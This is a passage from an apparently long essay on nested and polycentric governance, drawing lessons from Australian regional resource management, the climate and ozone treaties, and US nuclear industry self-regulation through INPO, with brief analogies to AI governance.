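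A larger federal fund, the Natural Heritage Trust, followed in 1997. A panel in each region recommended which local projects to pay for, a state panel reviewed those recommendations, and the federal minister decided. Most governments and regional bodies gave local groups little say in this arrangement. Marshall reports that voluntary cooperation suffered in many regions, and that many groups came to see the regional body as "just another level of bureaucracy".

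The Blackwood Basin Group in Western Australia, which covered 37,000 people, was a rare exception because it asked its constituents how it should make decisions. This led to nine zones. Local people nominated a committee for each zone, and the committees helped make the funding recommendations.

In 2000 and 2001 the federal and state governments reorganized the system again. They divided Australia into 56 regions, fewer than before, partly because related environmental problems seemed to need larger units and partly because the federal government wanted a manageable number of bodies to supervise. New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia made their regional bodies statutory authorities, while the other states and territories used more community-based structures. Each body wrote a plan, and once the governments had accredited it, they paid the body to deliver results.

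The Blackwood group became one of six subregions under the South West Catchments Council, which had to win the support of 193,000 people. At a workshop that Marshall convened in 2005, one complaint was that "we had a region imposed on us". The council struggled to persuade governments to fund the nine-zone system that already worked. Reporting to governments took money and time, and favoured quick, easily counted results over the slow work of building trust.

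Marshall's account of lost cooperation rests mainly on workshops and other people's reviews rather than before-and-after measurements. His later survey of farmers in three regions, *Polycentricity, reciprocity, and farmer adoption of conservation practices under community-based governance* (Marshall, 2009), gives a more mixed picture. The results suggested that the regional model could win more voluntary cooperation than farmers would otherwise have given, but that subregional bodies were better placed to do so because they were close enough to farmers to overcome habits of free-riding or resistance left by earlier, paternalistic programmes.

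### What later evaluations found

By June 2007 governments had spent about A$1 billion through the regional bodies. The Australian National Audit Office's *Regional Delivery Model for the Natural Heritage Trust* (2008) judged the model reasonable in the circumstances but found little evidence that it was achieving its national aims. Federal and state officials had agreed on only seven of 61 indicators of progress. In the plans of eight regional bodies, 80 of 163 targets for the condition of land and water were not measurable or lacked a clear deadline.

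Some of these failures began at higher levels of government. In 2005–06 governments took between 53 and 271 days from the start of the financial year to pay money into the accounts that funded the regions. The delays helped put 13 regional bodies at risk of insolvency. The regional boards did monitor their spending, and when a case of fraud occurred, the board discovered it.

The federal government then took back much of the control. Dale and colleagues (2020), in *Governing Community-Based Natural Resource Management in Australia*, attribute the change partly to the auditors' finding of little recorded evidence of improvement. From 2007 a new programme set targets centrally and made regional bodies compete with other groups for grants. Dale and colleagues conclude that this weakened the regions' ability to coordinate local work. Their evidence came largely from workshops with planners and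 officials in the field, who had reasons to favour strong regional bodies. The condition of Australia's natural resources continued to decline regardless, so neither arrangement can be called a success on the measure that matters most.

Since 2018 the relationship has become more openly commercial. The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the federal environment department had contracted 50 providers to deliver 225 projects in 54 regions, for A$450 million over five years. The department's work orders specified quantities such as kilometres of fencing and hectares of weeds treated. The auditors rated the programme partly effective.

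The regional bodies have also built a layer of their own. Their national association became a company in 2020, after two decades of looser cooperation, and each state and territory appoints one of its directors. NRM Regions Australia's *Annual Report 2023/2024* (2024) describes a slow and damaging change from one five-year funding programme to the next, which the association had spent years trying to prevent. The association sent a delegation of regional chief executives to Canberra to complain, and it won each region A$250,000 for emergency planning. Marshall had predicted in 2008 that the bodies would gain influence by acting together, and they did, though they all still work under federal contract.

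### Which lessons concern scaling up

Marshall drew seven lessons from this history and from cases elsewhere. Three of them restate the subsidiarity rule, with its conditions of representation and capacity. The other four bear more directly on scaling up:

- Higher levels should help lower ones gain the abilities they lack before taking a task away, and should not expect quick results.
- People will put effort into this only if they have secure rights to benefit from it.
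- Lower units should have as much freedom as possible in how they carry out their tasks.
- Governments often resist sharing power, whatever they promise, and local groups usually need allies higher up to overcome that resistance.

The need for secure rights is easy to overlook. The governments of Mali and Uganda gave elected local councils the right to manage natural resources but required them to follow restrictive central government plans, which left the councils little to decide.

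### A test for nesting

Nesting and an ordinary hierarchy with several offices look the same on an organization chart. They differ in whether the lower unit can make its own rules without the level above simply rewriting them, whether it can refuse an instruction about its own affairs and survive, and whether it helped design the level above and can help change it.

| Lower unit | Makes rules | Can refuse | Helps design the level above |
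|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry's regional office | Only within its orders | No | No |
| West Basin's water producers | Yes | Yes, unless a court binds them | Yes, they helped draft the law creating the district |
| Zones in the Blackwood basin | Partly, through shared funding decisions | Yes, cooperation was voluntary | Yes, the basin group consulted them |
| Australia's regional bodies after 2001 | Within plans that governments accredit | Only by risking their funding | They lobby, and governments decide |

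By this test, Australia's regional system lies between nesting and hierarchy, but closer to hierarchy. The question about refusal has to include its cost, because a body that depends on one funder may be formally free to refuse but unable to afford to.

Consultation alone does not satisfy the third question. The auditors praised the broad consultation behind the regional model, while Marshall found that governments had generally not consulted local groups about its structure. Both can be right if officials heard many views but made the decision themselves. The governments around the Great Lakes did much the same after 1985, when they drew up repair plans for 43 polluted areas. Officials described residents and agencies as equal members of a team, but the residents' groups only gave advice, and the plans did not change the agencies' powers.

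A sceptic could object that the distinction lets supporters of nesting explain away every failure. Curtis, Ross and colleagues (2014) argue in *The great experiment with devolved NRM governance* that critics of community engagement often base their case on inauthentic or poor practice. If only successes count as authentic, the claim that engagement works can never be shown to be wrong. The three questions avoid this problem only if someone answers them before the results are known.

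### When the centre should act

The case for local control is weak where one community's actions harm others. The Caribbean flying fish swims through the waters of at least six island nations, so a village that limits its own catch may only leave more for boats elsewhere. But the size of such effects has to matter too. The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger pointed out that almost any government activity has some effect across a border, which lets the European Commission defend nearly any centralization as consistent with subsidiarity.

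The other good reason to add a layer from above is that local groups lack the means to do some of the work themselves. When the Australian auditors surveyed the regional bodies, only 12 of the 50 that replied thought they had adequate scientific knowledge and data for their plans. It would have been wasteful for each of the 56 bodies to run its own research programme. Central governments can also give local groups legal standing and help enforce their agreements. Berkes concludes from the research on commons that neither local nor higher-level management works well alone.

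Another justification for central supervision in Australia was that the regional bodies were spending public money. When the federal department checked a selection of its providers' reports after 2018, it found many inaccuracies and gaps in the evidence that work had taken place. The central programmes also had regions covering the whole country, while Landcare groups existed only where farmers chose to form them. By 2008, all but one of the regions had an accredited plan.

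Applied to AI, the test shows who holds authority, but not whether people are safe. A developer would pass all three questions if it wrote its own safety rules, could refuse a regulator's request and helped draft the standards above it. Chiregad's farmers needed protection from the level above them, but the people a developer might harm need a level above the developer that can overrule its refusal, as the court eventually did with Hawthorne. That level also needs to know enough about the developer's work to avoid the irrigation department's mistake.

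## Climate change and the ozone layer

Hawthorne complied with West Basin's settlement because a California court ordered it to. No court can similarly order a country to burn less coal, because no government has authority over all the others. Researchers have argued for thirty years over whether lessons from managing canals and fisheries still apply without such an authority. Climate change has been their main test case. The natural comparison is the ozone layer, which governments have largely protected.

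### Does the same logic apply?

In *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, McGinnis and Ostrom (1996) argued that lessons from local commons apply to global ones, because many of the problems are alike in substance and the participants face a choice with the same underlying structure. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and receives a fraction of the benefit, much like a herder who keeps an animal off the pasture. They added that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. Nepal's irrigation department undermined those conditions on a small scale at Chiregad.

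Oran Young, a political scientist who studied international environmental agreements, doubted that findings about small groups could simply be scaled up. *The Institutional Dimensions of Environmental Change* (2002) treats this as a question to settle with evidence. One difficulty is that states make international agreements, but it is mostly firms and households that have to change their behavior. A farmer who agrees to a rotation can carry it out personally, whereas a government that signs a climate treaty must still persuade or compel power companies and drivers who took no part in the talks, and the next elected government may abandon the commitment.

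Young was also wary of assuming that governments would do better than users. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven, 2011) summarizes his account of a "tragedy of the public domain", in which checks and balances produce gridlock, well-organized interests win subsidies and tax breaks, and officials who benefit from existing rules defend them.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. Two problems can offer the same temptations to players who differ greatly in their ability to keep a promise. Ostrom herself came to stress the differences. In 1999 Ostrom and colleagues named six obstacles to governing global commons:

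1. *Numbers.* More participants make it harder to organize, agree on rules and enforce them. National and local bodies can help, but they can also get in the way.
2. *Cultural diversity.* It preserves many ways of managing resources, but makes shared interests harder to find, especially between rich and poor countries.
3. *Linked resources.* Climate and biodiversity affect each other in more complicated ways than a forest and a pasture do.
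4. *Speed of change.* Past lessons go out of date, so people learn less by doing.
5. *Consent.* A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and a government can hold out for special privileges before joining.
6. *One globe.* People who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere.

Getting every government to consent is very hard even when nearly all are willing. If each of 190 governments independently had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only about 15% of the time. Negotiators can raise the odds by asking for less. *Game theory* (2013), a commentary in the journal *Nature Climate Change*, describes the resulting trade-off, in which either few countries sign a demanding treaty or many sign a shallow one.

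These obstacles would not affect AI governance equally. Few companies train frontier models, so the number of participants is a smaller problem than it is for greenhouse gases, at least while training remains expensive. The speed of change, the need for consent and having only one planet are at least as troublesome for AI.

### Stern's verdict on the eight principles

Stern examined whether each of Ostrom's principles applies to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. Berge and van Laerhoven report that he calls these risks "common-pool hazards", meaning dangers that a technology's use creates for people other than its users.

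| Ostrom's principle | Does it apply? | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | No | The users may be the whole human population |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Possibly | Deciding which conditions matter, and enforcing rules worldwide |
| Users help change the rules | Yes | Huge numbers, hard science, different winners and losers |
| Monitors answer to users | Yes | Conflicts of interest, and uncertainty about what to monitor |
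| Penalties start small | Yes | Little authority to punish across borders |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | Yes | No common political system, and some parties not yet born |
| Freedom to make local rules | Yes | Local units can export their costs |
| Nested enterprises | Yes | The same |

Stern's argument is less encouraging than the column of yeses suggests, because he rewrote several principles before accepting them. He thought rules could perhaps suit the planet's conditions if they reflected the fact that carbon dioxide keeps warming the climate for at least a thousand years. A budget covering, say, forty years includes every tonne emitted in that time, whereas a target for a single future year lets a country emit freely until shortly before the deadline.

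He also widened participation from users to everyone who has an interest in the outcome or is likely to be harmed. The largest emitters rarely stand to lose the most, so rules written by emitters alone would probably favour them. Monitoring needed a similar correction. Large users are best placed to measure what they do but have reason to underreport it, so monitors should be independent of them. This is difficult when monitors rely on those users for money or essential information, as outside testers of AI systems often must.

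Stern's warning that local autonomy can backfire when units shift harm onto others applies directly to nested governance. A province with lax pollution rules may gain factories and jobs while the pollution does its damage abroad, and strict rules elsewhere may only push the activity to that province. Stern proposed restricting autonomy on some matters but not others, or giving units their own reasons to act in the wider interest. For example, companies sometimes accept costly environmental standards to protect their reputations, but this works only when customers or investors care and can tell which companies have complied.

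Like Marshall, he wanted higher levels to supply knowledge and money along with the freedom to act. Households, for example, often misjudge which actions save the most energy, and many cannot afford the most effective improvements.

Stern added four principles that local commons had seldom needed:

- Invest in science about the resource and the people who use it.
- Combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation.
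- Plan to revise institutions as knowledge changes.
- Use several kinds of institution together.

The second of these addresses two problems. When the science is uncertain, users are tempted to act on the most optimistic projection, and people with a private interest may control much of the research. AI regulators face both problems. Stern could not test his list as Ostrom had tested hers, because there are few successes in governing global commons to compare with the failures, so his list is best read as a set of informed proposals.

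### Ostrom's case for acting before a treaty

From 2009 until her death in 2012, Ostrom argued that cities, firms, households and national governments should cut emissions without waiting for a global agreement. She made the case in *The Challenge of Climate Change*, written after the Copenhagen negotiations of December 2009 exposed deep disagreement among the major states. Climate change has global effects, but it results from many smaller decisions about heating, transport and power. Every reduction also helps somewhat, because the harm increases with emissions rather than starting at a single threshold.

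Standard theory predicts that nobody will voluntarily cut greenhouse gas emissions. Ostrom replied that many ways of cutting them also bring local benefits. People who cycle to work become healthier, insulation lowers heating bills, and measures against city smog also reduce greenhouse gases. She cited research suggesting that a family could cut its energy use and emissions by around 30% through better insulation, carpooling and a more efficient car.

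Suppose a measure costs a city 10 units and brings the world climate benefits of 100, of which the city receives 1. The city will not act for that benefit alone. If the measure also saves it 12 units in fuel and hospital bills, the city comes out 3 ahead and should act whatever others do. If the measure costs 30 instead, the city loses 17 and will not act, even though the world would gain far more than 30. Side benefits can therefore be enough to justify cheaper measures, but expensive ones need some form of collective agreement. Similarly, an AI developer can recover the cost of testing that makes its product more reliable, but may not recover the cost of a long delay that protects only strangers.

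Ostrom's other reason was trust. People who suspect that everyone else is free riding put effort into appearing to comply, and it is hard to reassure them about strangers on the other side of the world. Local monitoring can help. In a study of 178 forest user groups in twelve countries, she and two colleagues found that regular monitoring by the group mattered more to the forest's condition than formal organization, dependence on the forest or the group's social ties.

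Her energy example was more modest. In April 2008, Sacramento's electricity utility began sending 35,000 randomly chosen customers statements that compared their energy use with that of 100 neighbours in similar homes. Efficient households also got one or two smiley faces. After six months, the customers who received comparisons had cut their use by 2% more than those who got ordinary statements. The effect was cheap to obtain, and the random selection makes it credible, but it is tiny compared with the reductions needed to limit climate change.

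Ostrom also questioned whether larger governments know better. In the late 1980s, fishers in Newfoundland warned that the northern cod was close to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own model of the stock, which scientists later found to be flawed. In 1992 it had to close the fishery. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) trace part of the error to officials who treated separate cod populations as one and relied on data from offshore boats.

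Ostrom did not think local action could replace global policy. She called the efforts of any single country, even a rich one, grossly inadequate on their own. She also warned that some local schemes would attract people who wanted the funding and only pretended to cut emissions.

### A game with many small enforcers

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) modelled this argument mathematically in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*. Players meet in groups, and each starts with some money. Cooperators contribute part of it to prevent a disaster, and defectors keep everything. If enough members of a group contribute, all of them keep what they have left. Otherwise they lose it with probability *r*, the risk. Punishers are cooperators who also pay towards an institution that fines defectors. Over time, players tend to copy those who are doing better.

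In an illustrative game, four players each have 10 units, contributing costs 1, and the group needs three contributions. If exactly two others contribute, a player who joins them keeps 9 for certain, while one who refuses can expect 10 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the risk of losing everything if the group falls short. Contributing is then the better choice if *r* is above 10%. But if all three others contribute, the fourth player gains by refusing, and if fewer than two do, one more contribution is wasted. A player who cannot tell which case applies may well not contribute. A fine of 2 units for refusing makes contributing the better choice in every case.

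Punishers pay for the institution that imposes the fine. In the local version, each group can have its own institution if enough of its members are punishers, while in the global version a single institution serves everyone and needs enough punishers in the whole population. Suppose both versions require a quarter of the members to be punishers, and 10 players out of 100 are. The global institution can't start, because it needs 25. A group of four needs only one, and about 35% of randomly drawn groups will have at least that many. Enforcement can therefore begin in some places, and others can copy it if it works.

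Vasconcelos and colleagues found that local institutions spread cooperation widely, mostly when players saw the risk as low, while a global institution improved cooperation only marginally at best. When the risk is high, fear of the loss already gives players a reason to contribute. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015), in *Cooperation Dynamics of Polycentric Climate Governance*, added rich and poor players to the model and again found several institutions more efficient than one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, compared fines with rewards. Local schemes still did better than global ones, but the best local schemes used only rewards. Vasconcelos worked on all three models, so their agreement is better evidence about this type of game than about the world.

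The models depend on a group escaping disaster when it reaches its target, even if its neighbours fail. This is not quite true of the climate and would be false for a weakest-link risk from AI. If each of 100 players has a 90% chance of contributing, a group of four that needs three contributions gets them about 95% of the time. If everyone's safety required all 100 contributions, the population would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) describes this kind of problem, in which one group can develop and use a technology with global consequences on its own, as especially urgent.

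AI would break other assumptions of the game too. The game's institutions can identify who has contributed, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has taken a safety test seriously. Players who suffer a disaster stay in the game and can copy those who avoided one, which may not be possible after an AI disaster. Punishers can fine every defector in the group, whereas a developer in another country might ignore the fine.

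### What the Paris pledges have delivered

The Paris Agreement of 2015 took a partly bottom-up approach. Each country writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and updates it every five years. Other governments can examine the pledge, but nobody can fine a country for missing it. The agreement is therefore a more direct test of Ostrom's hope that action can start from below than of the game, where much of the cooperation came from enforcement.

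The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges with what is needed to limit warming. Its 2026 assessment, reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), finds that the world can no longer avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, the agreement's more ambitious limit. On the best remaining path, warming peaks at about 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, but the pledges fall far short of what that path requires.

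| Change in global emissions from 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their pledges | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |
| Path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C | −18% | −45% |

Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024. The shortfall in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes even if countries also delivered the pledges they made conditional on outside help, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is more than a quarter of today's emissions. Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century. The pledges lead to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

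A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their pledges. Fewer than a third of the parties had submitted new pledges by then. About two-thirds of countries now have, but the outlook is no better. The United States has left the agreement, which by itself raises projected warming by 0.06–0.07°C, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). The tracker, an independent assessment of governments' climate policies, finds that combined progress has been stalled for five years because policy reversals in countries including the United States, Canada and New Zealand have cancelled out advances elsewhere.

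Some evidence also supports Ostrom's view. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016. UNEP finds that climate policies do reduce emissions and that solar and wind power have repeatedly outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. In 2025 clean electricity met all the growth in global demand. Much of this progress seems to come from the side benefits she described, since countries build solar farms partly because the power is cheap and does not depend on imported fuel. The Paris Agreement's own contribution is uncertain because nobody can observe the same decade without it.

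The record of cities is similarly mixed. Angel Hsu and colleagues reported in 2020 that about 60% of more than 1,000 European cities were on track to meet their 2020 emissions targets. The cities supplied their own data and also benefited from national and European policies. Dietz and colleagues concluded from early research that voluntary schemes for companies succeed when the first firms to act gain an advantage over the laggards, and when governments use other measures alongside the schemes. This evidence suggests that lower levels of governance can contribute a good deal, but are most effective when a higher level also presses for action.

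Critics of the polycentric approach can fairly say that it has not ended free riding or differences in power. Dietz and colleagues warned that powerful users can ignore the rules or reshape them in their own interest. Stern gave the example of parts of the American coal and oil industries, which helped generate opposition to climate science. Large companies can also escape some of the damage by moving elsewhere. Adding more centres of decision does not remove this power, and it may give powerful users more places to exercise it.

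### Why the ozone treaty did better

The ozone layer shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy it. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit these gases. Dietz and colleagues note that until then, concentrations of the main ozone-depleting gases had been rising faster than those of carbon dioxide. The rise slowed by the early 1990s, and by 2003 concentrations appeared to have stabilized, while carbon dioxide kept rising.

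The treaty's designers dealt with a simpler industry. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was well placed to sell replacements. A government could change the behavior of millions of refrigerator owners by regulating a few factories. The US government also estimated that the benefits at home, mainly from preventing skin cancers, would far exceed the cost of the cuts.

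The Montreal Protocol's rules on membership were just as important. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled gases, had ratified it. This safeguard was much like the 80% clause in West Basin's contract. Members then restricted trade in these gases, and in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined.

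The trade limits reduced the incentive to free ride. In an ordinary climate treaty, a country gains more from staying out as more of the others join, because it benefits from their efforts without contributing. Under the Montreal rules, each new member left the countries outside with one fewer trading partner. Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a common fund. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

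| Question | Greenhouse gases | Ozone-depleting gases |
|---|---|---|
| Does a unit's failure stay inside it? | No | No |
| Do the rule-makers bear the loss? | Partly, but much of it falls on poorer countries and later generations | Largely, since the main producers expected serious harm at home |
| Do the rules reach every relevant unit? | Most countries pledge, but they can weaken a pledge or leave | Yes, and trade limits made staying out costly |
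| Can the group learn from failure? | With difficulty, because the damage lasts so long | Yes, governments tightened the limits as evidence grew |
| Do higher layers build on lower ones, and can they act when those fail? | They build on national pledges but cannot enforce them | They rely on national laws and can restrict trade |

The treaty's wide coverage explains this success better than nesting does. A few governments set limits and then made it unattractive for others to remain outside them. Cheap substitutes made such wide coverage possible, because few countries would have accepted the trade rules if giving up CFCs had meant giving up refrigeration. The treaty did have layers, because national governments carried out what they had agreed internationally. But the companies did not form local associations that later federated, as the zanjeras did, and local self-government played little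 part in the result.

Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers. It is closer to fossil fuels in that it has no obvious substitute that would provide the same profits and military advantages without the danger. Restrictions on outsiders could still work if members of an agreement controlled something every developer needs, which is why proposals for AI treaties often focus on advanced chips.

The ozone treaty has also had time to correct violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Air samples helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Several years of violations delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not stop it. An AI developer that skipped its safety tests would leave no comparable trace for outsiders to measure, and other countries might find out only after the system had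 done harm.

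## Nuclear power operators after Three Mile Island

Outsiders can detect a banned gas by sampling the air, but they usually have to go inside a company to see whether its safety work is real. American nuclear power companies have allowed such checks since soon after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned much of the public against nuclear power, and regulators tightened the rules for every plant in the country, including the well-run ones.

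Nuclear plant owners concluded that one careless company could ruin them all. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread good practice. In *Hostages of Each Other*, named after this predicament, Joseph Rees judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide failures. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle.

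### From the control room to Vienna

Seven layers now surround an American reactor, and their powers differ greatly.

| Layer | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant staff | Run the reactor and report problems | Depend on their managers for a response |
| Utility | Hire, train, spend money and close its own plant | Loses income whenever the plant is idle |
| INPO | Inspect and rate plants, share lessons, press executives | Cannot fine a company or close a plant |
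| Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) | Require INPO membership and charge riskier plants more | Does not run or license plants |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | License, inspect, fine and close plants | Examines management less closely than INPO does |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Review plants and share lessons across borders | Cannot compel its members |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Publish safety standards and send review teams to countries that invite them | Cannot enforce the standards |

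*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. Its teams, which include people who run similar plants elsewhere, watch a plant's crews at work, present their findings to the company's executives and give the plant a confidential rating. INPO also shows chief executives how their plants compare with everyone else's, and much of the peer pressure comes from that comparison.

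NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. It covers damage to the plants themselves and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. After heavy losses, it can charge each member ten times its annual premium, according to the rating agency AM Best. Harm to the public falls under a separate federal scheme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, part of a total pool of more than $16 billion. Nearly all the rest would come from charging owners after an accident, at more than $160 million for each of about 95 reactors, so every company has money at stake in how the others behave. The scheme also caps what the companies owe, and the public would bear some of the cost of an accident that exceeded the cap.

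WANO was founded in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It extends INPO's method of peer review to most of the world's plants. Its Atlanta centre works alongside INPO and covers countries from Canada to South Africa. The IAEA also carries out compulsory inspections, but these are meant to stop governments from diverting nuclear material to weapons.

### What INPO knew about Peach Bottom

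The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, in southern Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline there. Supervisors would not confront or correct poor work, and plant managers expected head office to overturn any firm discipline. INPO reported these concerns to the company's two top executives.

A year later INPO inspected again, earlier than normal, and gave the plant its lowest rating. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately after a mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. Similar mistakes had already happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on them. INPO next inspected the plant that October, found some improvement and raised the rating by one step.

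The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also seen warning signs. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) records that in June 1985 an agency inspector saw an operator apparently asleep on duty. A year later the agency, which had already imposed three fines, proposed another for a series of operator errors. In November 1986 its chairman raised his concerns with the company's chief executive in person.

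Late that year the company placed six contract engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, got no adequate response and went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, a week after receiving new information, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

The company's own investigation then produced allegations that essentially every control-room operator had at some time slept or been inattentive on duty. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

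Peer pressure had failed even though INPO's diagnosis was largely right. For more than two years INPO sent its warnings privately to executives, who could answer each one with another improvement plan while the plant kept earning money. INPO's link to the insurer, NEIL, did not help enough either. Philadelphia Electric had told INPO in November 1984 to send NEIL its evaluations, so the insurer was entitled to see the poor ratings. INPO's inspectors also seem to have missed that operators were sleeping, perhaps because crews stay awake when visitors are watching. The people who exposed the sleeping worked beside the operators every day and could report to an agency with the power to act.

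### How INPO reached the board

After the shutdown, the company could not restart Peach Bottom until it had satisfied the NRC. Its first recovery plan, in August 1987, put too much of the blame on the plant and too little on head office. In October the NRC suspended its review and asked for a better plan. A panel of industry experts, which INPO had formed at the company's request, also told the executives that they were failing to accept responsibility. The chief operating officer replied that an outside consultancy had found that the problems were unique to the plant. The next day the consultancy's president told Pate that the problems originated in head office, and that the executives had known this for weeks.

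Pate had already briefed a committee of the company's board in August. On 11 January 1988 he sent its chairman a twelve-page history of the case, in which he called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to give the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

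Austin, the company's president and chief operating officer, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 29 January with a note that it raised no new substantive issues (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* records that in March the company named a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and announced the chief executive's retirement. A full recovery plan followed in April, after what the NRC called "considerable prodding" from itself and other outside organizations. The first reactor restarted in 1989.

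Trout says INPO leaked damaging information to the NRC to bring the executives down. Pate's letter shows that he was more open, asking the company itself to pass the information on. Either way, INPO needed the regulator. INPO could tell the directors, with the authority of people who ran such plants, that their executives were the problem. The directors had much more reason to listen while the NRC kept the plant closed and it earned nothing.

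Pate also warned against adding too many layers of oversight. The recovery plans included inspectors on every shift, a larger quality department, a stronger review board, outside experts, and meetings to oversee these measures. He thought some of them were necessary but that together they were excessive. Employees would conclude that the company did not trust its new managers, and the managers would feel less responsible for what happened on their shifts. Extra supervision can therefore weaken a lower unit even if that unit keeps all its formal powers.

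### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Both results suggest that plants were run better, but they measure reliability and are only indirect evidence of safety.

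No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. If each reactor had a one in 4,500 chance of a meltdown each year, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. At one in 1,500, the chance would be 5%. The record therefore makes an annual risk much above one in 1,500 per reactor unlikely, but it cannot show how far below that the true risk is.

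INPO's contribution is also hard to separate from other changes. The NRC rewrote its rules on training and control rooms after 1979, operators gained decades of experience, and some troubled plants closed. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to use as a comparison. Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how the industry's habits changed but are not enough to determine how much of the improvement INPO caused.

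INPO's failures are easier to identify than its successes. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, agreed that the plant's owner, INPO and the NRC had all failed there. He argued that because INPO's standards are higher than the legal minimum, any plant that falls below the minimum has already fallen below INPO's standards, and INPO has failed to correct it. This is a fair test of INPO's enforcement, but it counts only the failures, and outsiders cannot easily count the plants that INPO corrected in private.

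### Similar layers at Fukushima

Japan had most of the same layers in 2011. Its utilities had an industry safety institute and belonged to WANO, the government had a nuclear regulator, and an IAEA team had reviewed the regulatory system in 2007. On 11 March a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which had defences against waves of about 6 metres. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

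The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres could hit it. The company did not strengthen the plant's defences, and it gave the regulator the figure only four days before the 2011 disaster. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

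A whistleblower's case in Japan contrasts with Peach Bottom. In 2000 a former General Electric inspector told the Japanese government that Tokyo Electric had concealed cracks in a reactor at Fukushima. Officials gave his name to the company, and the public did not learn of the concealment for two years.

Peer review did not fill the gap. WANO's reviews concentrated on how crews ran their plants and gave little attention to whether the plants' design could withstand a flood. WANO also could not force improvements. After the accident it added aspects of design and emergency planning to its reviews and committed to more frequent visits. The IAEA's team had advised Japan to clarify the roles of its safety bodies, but the government was free to ignore the advice.

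### Nuclear power against the five questions

A serious accident at one plant can damage the whole industry. Trout notes that Japan kept nearly all its reactors closed for several years after Fukushima. The physical harm is severe but limited, so regulators and other operators can still respond even after a meltdown.

The companies that run INPO bear an unusually large share of the losses from weak rules, through their reputations and insurance. People near a plant bear other losses but do not choose INPO's standards.

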